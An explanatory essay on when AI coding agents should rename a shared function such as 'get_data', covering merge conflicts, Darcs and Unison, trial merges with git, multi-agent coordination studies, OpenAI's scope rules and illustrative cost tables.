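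The programs still contained semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations, mismatched types and references to things that didn't exist. Pugachev estimates their rate at about 5% to 10%, but he inspected only 60 runs by hand. He also reports rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which contradict that estimate because no mixture of them could average below 20%. His inspection therefore isn't a reliable measure of how common these conflicts are.

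None of the tasks involved renaming existing code. A shared document should help Chloe, because she could see the new name as soon as the agent changed it. But anyone who ran the program while the agent was partway through its 61 edits would get an error.

In Pugachev's system, if two agents insert text in the same place, the document keeps both insertions. If one agent replaces `get_data` with `load_invoice` while David replaces it with `fetch_invoice`, the document could end up containing `load_invoicefetch_invoice`. Every copy would contain this same name, so the system would have no textual conflict to report.

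### Recording a rename as a rename

All these methods have to repair a problem that begins when somebody saves a rename as a collection of edited lines. Darcs, a version-control system older than Git, can save it as a replacement instead. For the billing program, the developer would enter:

```
darcs replace get_data load_invoice store.py remind.py report.py api.py
```

Darcs records that one word replaces another in each of these files. When it combines this change with Anna's, it can adapt her edit to the new name, giving `load_invoice(int(invoice_id))`. It can also change the name in the lines Chloe adds to remind.py. RefMerge works similarly, but it has to infer that a rename took place.

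Like a whole-word text search, Darcs would also rename the weather feed's `get_data` if that were in one of the listed files. It would miss a call in a new file that an open branch adds. The developer also has to use the `replace` command. If an agent edits the text directly, Darcs records ordinary line changes, which don't rename calls on other branches.

The programming language Unison goes further by storing names separately from code. It identifies each function by a hash, a long string of characters calculated from the function's contents. When one function calls another, Unison stores the called function's hash instead of its name. It then looks up the name for each hash in a separate list to display the code in readable form.

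In a Unison version of the billing program, renaming `get_data` would change its entry in the list but none of the 60 references, so Anna's edit would not conflict with the rename. If Chloe typed `get_data` on her branch, Unison would store the function's hash, so her call would still work after the merge and would appear under the new name.

People would still have to agree on names. David and the agent would have chosen different names for the same function, and Hugo and the agent would each have given the same name to a different function. But they would disagree only in the list of names, not in the code that calls the functions. Text outside the program, such as a configuration file or an old error report, would still contain `get_data`.

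Ordinary Git projects get neither benefit, because Git stores snapshots of files and has no record that 61 edited lines were a single rename. A team can configure Git to use a different merge program for certain files, but Git passes that program the versions of only one file at a time. A program merging remind.py wouldn't automatically receive the declaration in store.py, so it would need another way to detect the rename.

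Switching systems would be far more disruptive for most teams than an occasional rename conflict. Teams moving to Darcs would have to move their history and give up many services built around Git, while those moving to Unison would have to rewrite their program in another language. A team that stays with Git can get some of the same benefit by rerunning a rename script, since the script records the rename operation and Git does not.

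## What should an agent do before it renames a shared symbol?

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a rounding error in the billing program's payment reminders. The agent opens remind.py, follows the call to `get_data` into store.py and decides the function has a poor name. The fix changes two lines, but the rename, which nobody asked for, would change 61.

Here the agent should usually fix the error, leave `get_data` alone and mention the name in its report. No experiment has tested this advice, which is based on the trouble a rename causes other people, how little of their work the agent can see, and what the user requested.

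### Five choices

| Choice | What the agent does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| leave the name | fixes the rounding error and nothing else | later readers, who still have a vague name |
| mention it | adds a sentence to its report | the user, who spends a few seconds reading it |
| ask | proposes the rename and waits for an answer | the user, who has to stop and decide |
| add an alias | makes `load_invoice` a second name for the function | readers who come across both names, and whoever finishes the change |
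| rename separately | opens a pull request with only the rename, at a time the team has agreed | reviewers, and anyone whose branch is still open |

All of these keep the rename out of the bug fix's pull request. A reviewer reading 63 changed lines may miss a mistake in the two that fix the bug, and an argument about the name would delay the fix. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, analysed 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that larger ones were less likely to merge, even after controlling for which agent wrote them and whether anyone reviewed them. This is only an association, since large changes may also be more ambitious or less welcome.

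Nachuma and Zibran found that pull requests were also less likely to be merged after a force push, which replaces commits that reviewers may already have read. Rebasing a rename onto a newer `main` normally requires a force push. An agent can avoid repeated force pushes by opening the rename's pull request only when the team is ready to merge it.

Before a rename merges, the agent can undo it simply by deleting the branch. Undoing it afterwards takes a second rename, which edits the same 61 lines and any calls people have since written with the new name. People who had updated their branches to use `load_invoice` would then have to change them back.

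### What the agent can check

The agent can count the references with a language server or a text search. It can also list the open pull requests and pushed branches, and see which of them touch the 25 affected files. To find out whether they conflict with the rename, it can commit the rename on a temporary branch, here called `rename-test`, and run two trial merges for each open branch:

```
git fetch origin
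git branch -r --no-merged origin/main                   (lists the open branches)
git merge-tree --write-tree origin/main origin/anna     (without the rename)
git merge-tree --write-tree rename-test origin/anna     (with the rename)
```

If only the second merge conflicts, the rename caused the conflict. If both merges conflict, Anna's branch already conflicted with `main`, and the agent has to compare the two lists of conflicts to see whether the rename adds any.

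Chloe's branch merges cleanly both times, although her new call to `get_data` will fail. The agent can still find the call, because `git merge-tree` prints an identifier for the merged files and `git grep` can search them:

```
git grep -nw get_data 4f2a9c1
4f2a9c1:remind.py:8:    invoice = get_data(invoice_id)
```

Searching the same files for `def load_invoice` would find Hugo's duplicate function. Neither search finds names that the program constructs at runtime, so building and testing the merged code is a stronger check, though it takes longer.

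Trial merges are fast. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) timed 5,940 of them and found a median of 0.02 seconds, with 95% taking half a second or less. They recommend checking every pair of changes when local merges are this fast, instead of predicting which pairs will conflict. At the median speed, checking all eight colleagues' branches twice would take about a third of a second.

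Their results also show why comparing lists of edited files isn't enough. Of 167 conflicts between agents' pull requests, 79 (47.3%) involved two pull requests that had edited none of the same files. This can happen when the branches start at different times:

1. Anna starts a branch on Monday and edits line 4 of api.py.
2. On Tuesday, the team merges somebody else's change to the same line.
3. On Wednesday, an agent starts a branch from the new `main` and edits only report.py.

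Anna's branch conflicts with the agent's in api.py, a file the agent never touched, because the agent's branch includes Tuesday's change and Anna's doesn't. Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild the 79 pairs with both changes starting from the same commit. They succeeded with 48, and all 48 merged cleanly.

In a case like this, Anna would have had the conflict with `main` even without the agent. Subramanian and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the 79 conflicts were like this, because their data didn't include `main` as it stood at the time. A team has its own `main`, so it can check with the first of the two trial merges. The 47.3% also comes from a sample with unusually many pairs by different agents, so the share in ordinary projects may differ.

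When each check means building the program and running an hour of tests, it helps to choose what to check first. Subramanian and colleagues trained two simple models on information such as the age of each branch and the files changed since the common ancestor. A team that checked only the third of branch pairs that a model ranked riskiest would have found 81% to 83% of the textual conflicts. The researchers did not test whether the ranking also finds failed builds. For a rename, an agent could start with the branches that add new occurrences of the old name.

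### What the agent cannot see

Even perfect trial merges cover only work that people have pushed to a place the agent can read. Grace may have two days of commits on her laptop, a customer may have a private copy of the program, and another repository may import store.py. David may also be planning to split the file next week, so the agent would be renaming a function that is about to move.

The list of branches can also include some that their owners abandoned years ago but never deleted. The agent can check the date of a branch's last commit, but only the owner knows whether she plans to resume work on the branch.

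If every trial merge is clean, no branch the agent can read currently has a textual conflict with the rename. The agent or its user has to ask the people involved about any other conflicts.

### Telling other agents

If the colleagues are also using agents, the agents could in principle tell each other about their plans. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how well this works on 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents worked on separate copies of the same version of a project, and each had to add a different feature. Each agent saw only its own assignment, but the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two changes and ran the tests for both features.

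Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks. One agent adding both features succeeded roughly twice as often. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. These models date from 2025, and current ones may coordinate better.

Evidence from pairs of agents working together suggests that an agent should announce a rename before making it, giving the old name, the new name and the list of files. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but didn't significantly improve any model's success rate. Pairs had a conflict in 29.4% of tasks when an agent sent a plan in the first turn, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts mentioned more line numbers and file paths. Early planning may partly be a sign of a run that was going well anyway, though the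 difference in conflict rates appeared at nearly every level of difficulty.

Khatua and colleagues explain why fewer conflicts did not change the success rate by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. In one case, two agents agreed on line ranges but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, so the merged program failed. The researchers read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of them to an agent that had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist.

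An agent that understands a message about an upcoming rename may still be unable to act on it. If Chloe's agent learns that `get_data` will soon become `load_invoice`, it can't call `load_invoice` yet, because her branch has no such function and the tests would fail. The message needs to include something she can use, such as a script to run after the merge. Alternatively, the team could merge an alias first, and Chloe could then pull it into her branch.

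The CooperBench tasks are based on small pull requests that touched very few files, so they don't show how agents would handle a rename across 25 files.

### What OpenAI tells its agents about scope

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has a rule about scope that bears on unrequested renames. Scope means the goals that a model may pursue for the user and the side effects that the user accepts. The model has to stay within the agreed scope even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the model should tell the user and ask for approval.

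The second rule is to keep side effects small. OpenAI wants models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and "minimally disruptive — to the user, as well as non-users". Anna and Chloe are non-users here because they didn't ask the agent for anything, but they would still have to repair their branches.

In the document's example, a user asks for a fix to a memory leak in an image-processing function. The model changes that function to free the memory and reports what it did. Read the same way, a request to fix the rounding error doesn't cover renaming `get_data` across the program. It probably covers renaming a temporary variable in one of the two lines the agent has to rewrite, since this changes no extra lines that could conflict with other people's work.

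OpenAI doesn't want agents to ask before every small step either. Too many confirmation requests could teach users to approve everything automatically. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents with incomplete instructions should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

OpenAI added the rules on scope and side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Its summaries of later updates, the latest from August 2026, don't list any change to these rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document, so a user can't assume that an agent will obey the rules.

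OpenAI (2025) gives more specific instructions in its published prompt for Codex, which tells the agent never to revert changes it didn't make unless the user asks. A later version of the prompt, copied on the website Tech Dev Notes, has the same rule. If Elif has renamed `get_data` but not yet committed the edits, the agent should not restore the old name. Mintlify's *Codex CLI*, an unofficial summary and so a weaker source, lists minimal, focused changes among the agent's instructions.

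OpenAI treats requested refactoring as normal work, and its *Refactor your codebase* suggests using Codex to modernise old code in small passes that people can review. A team that wants to forbid unrequested cross-file renames can say so in its agent instructions. Bitcoin Core's rule against combining a fix with a refactoring would be a good model.

### What a rename costs now and later

A rough calculation can help an agent choose between renaming now, waiting and leaving the name as it is. Suppose the new name, `load_invoice`, saves each of 100 future readers one minute, and the rename takes 30 minutes to review. Five branches are open. Under the earlier model, each has a 24% chance of a textual conflict, which takes 20 minutes to resolve. One of the branches also adds a call to the old name, causing a build conflict that takes an hour to find and fix.

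If the team waits until all five branches have merged, two people will read the old name in the meantime. These numbers are illustrative.

| Minutes | Rename now | Wait for the branches |
|---|---|---|
| time saved for readers | 100 | 98 |
| review | −30 | −30 |
| textual conflicts (5 × 24% × 20) | −24 | 0 |
| build conflict | −60 | 0 |
| total | −14 | +68 |

Renaming now loses 14 minutes overall, while renaming a little later saves 68. The person who asked for the rounding fix wouldn't notice the loss, because the owners of the five branches would do the 84 minutes of repairs.

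Changing the inputs can change the best choice:

| Change to the example | Rename now | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −14 | +68 | wait |
| twice as many readers | +86 | +168 | wait |
| no build conflict | +46 | +68 | wait |
| eight people spend 5 minutes each getting used to the new name | −54 | +28 | wait |
| the new name saves 10 seconds per reader instead of a minute | −97 | −14 | leave the name |
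| AI cuts the repairs to 2 minutes per textual conflict and 5 for the build conflict | +63 | +68 | wait, but only just |
| the same, and 20 people read the old name during the wait | +63 | +50 | rename now |

The result depends most on the time saved per reader, which is the hardest number to estimate. Waiting is worthwhile only if the new name saves each reader more than about 18 seconds. The experiments on names give no reason to expect that replacing a vague but accurate name with a more specific one saves each reader a full minute, so for many unrequested renames the best choice may be to keep the old name.

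A rename is more valuable when more people will read the name, but it isn't more urgent. In the original example, renaming now is better than waiting only if more than 84 people would read the old name before the branches merge. That might happen if one branch stays open for a year. The team could then merge the other four, rename the symbol, and accept one conflict.

The gain from waiting also depends on nobody starting new work that uses the old name in the meantime. If a new branch causes one build conflict of the same size, the gain falls from 68 minutes to 8.

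Delaying every change that might overlap with another would slow work far more than delaying only renames. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this with the pull-request histories of 97 projects. Doing one pull request at a time avoided all overlaps between edited files, but the work took 167% longer in the median project. Delaying only the pull requests that a model predicted would overlap avoided about 92% of the overlaps and took 65% longer. A rename is one of the easiest changes to delay because usually nobody's work is waiting on it.

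### Should agents tidy up as they go?

Many programmers follow the boy scout rule, which is to leave code a little cleaner than they found it. Their best argument is that cleanup put off until later often never happens. A team rarely sets aside a week to improve names, but a person who has just worked out what `get_data` does is in a good position to rename it. So is an agent that has just read the function and its callers, and it may not have that context in the next session.

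This is a good argument for small improvements to code that a task already changes, but a weaker one for a cross-file rename, which reaches 24 files the person was not otherwise working on. A programmer who tidies up a shared function also tends to know her colleagues, hears about it when she breaks their work, and has limited time for tidying. Agents can work on many tasks at once, and if each follows its own taste, they could keep renaming each other's functions.

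Bad names accumulate when an agent keeps strictly to its task, and each month of delay may make the eventual rename larger. Without renaming anything, the agent can keep the problem from being forgotten by adding the name to a list that the team reviews every month or two. A list is easier to find later than a remark in a chat window, and it lets people judge several names together. It has to be short enough to read, so the agent should include only names that could mislead someone using the symbol.

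Another objection is that questions interrupt people. One question about a name may take the user five minutes, including the time to get back to other work, and an agent that asks about every doubtful name would be unbearable. Still, five minutes is little compared with 84 minutes of repairs. The agent can also finish the requested work first and ask at the end, so that no one has to wait for an answer. A useful question contains what the user needs to decide:

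> The rounding error is fixed. The name `get_data` doesn't make it clear that the function fetches a single invoice. Renaming it to `load_invoice` would change 61 lines in 25 files, conflict with four open branches and break a new call on a fifth. Should I prepare the rename as a separate pull request, to be merged after those branches?

If the agent is working overnight and nobody can answer, it should leave the name and include the same facts in its report.

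The strongest argument against waiting is that AI may soon make conflicts take almost no time to repair. In the table, quick repairs cut the advantage of waiting from 82 minutes to 5. This argument assumes that agents resolve rename conflicts reliably, which no published study has tested, and that somebody notices calls like Chloe's in time.

The team also loses almost nothing by waiting until next Friday if an agent can redo the whole rename in a few minutes then. If most future readers are agents that open store.py anyway, a clearer name may save them only seconds instead of a minute.

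### When the user asked for the rename

If the user says "rename `get_data` to `load_invoice` everywhere", the agent doesn't need to argue about whether the old name was good enough. It should still run the trial merges, since the user may not know about Chloe's branch. If there are conflicts, the agent can prepare the change and tell the user which branches it affects before anyone merges it. The user can still decide to go ahead, perhaps because a release is due.

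The request covers only that one symbol. If the agent notices other names that could be made consistent, such as `get_items` and `get_record`, it should suggest those renames instead of making them, because agents have been poor at telling which related names a developer wants changed.

A broad request such as "clean up the billing code" is harder to interpret. It probably permits new names inside functions, but it's less clear that the user expects changes in every file that calls those functions. Asking the user one question at the start can prevent a lot of unwanted work.

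### When the user works alone

When a user works alone on a project, a rename can't break colleagues' branches. Without the textual and build conflicts in the example, renaming now gains 70 minutes, and the review may take less than the assumed half hour. The agent can reasonably suggest the rename as soon as it has finished the fix. It should still get the user's agreement, because she knows the old name and may have scripts elsewhere that use it.

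A user who works alone may still have an unfinished branch from last month or several agents running at once. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises against letting two Codex sessions modify the same files. That rule is hard to follow when a rename touches 25 files, so the simplest solution is to let the other sessions finish first.

### When the name is misleading

In the earlier case, where `get_data` also marks the invoice as paid, a better name prevents mistakes as well as saving reading time, so the agent shouldn't leave the misleading name for a monthly list.

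A rename can save much more time than in the first example. If each reading of the old name has a 2% chance of causing an error that takes five hours to repair, the rename saves an average of six more minutes per reading. With the minute it already saved, that makes 700 minutes over 100 readings. The net saving would be 586 minutes if the agent renames now and 656 if it waits, so a short wait is still better. Renaming now becomes better once more than 12 people would read the old name before the branches merge.

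The agent can also reduce the danger immediately by adding a one-line comment above the function, or an alias with an accurate name for new code to use. Either addition changes almost nothing that anyone else is editing. It would still go beyond a request to fix a rounding error, so the agent should propose it to the user and explain the risk.

The agent also can't be sure that the name is wrong rather than the code. Perhaps `get_data` was only supposed to fetch an invoice, and somebody added the payment step by mistake. Renaming it to `load_invoice_and_mark_paid` would then make the bug look deliberate. Someone who knows what the function is for has to decide whether to change the name or the code.
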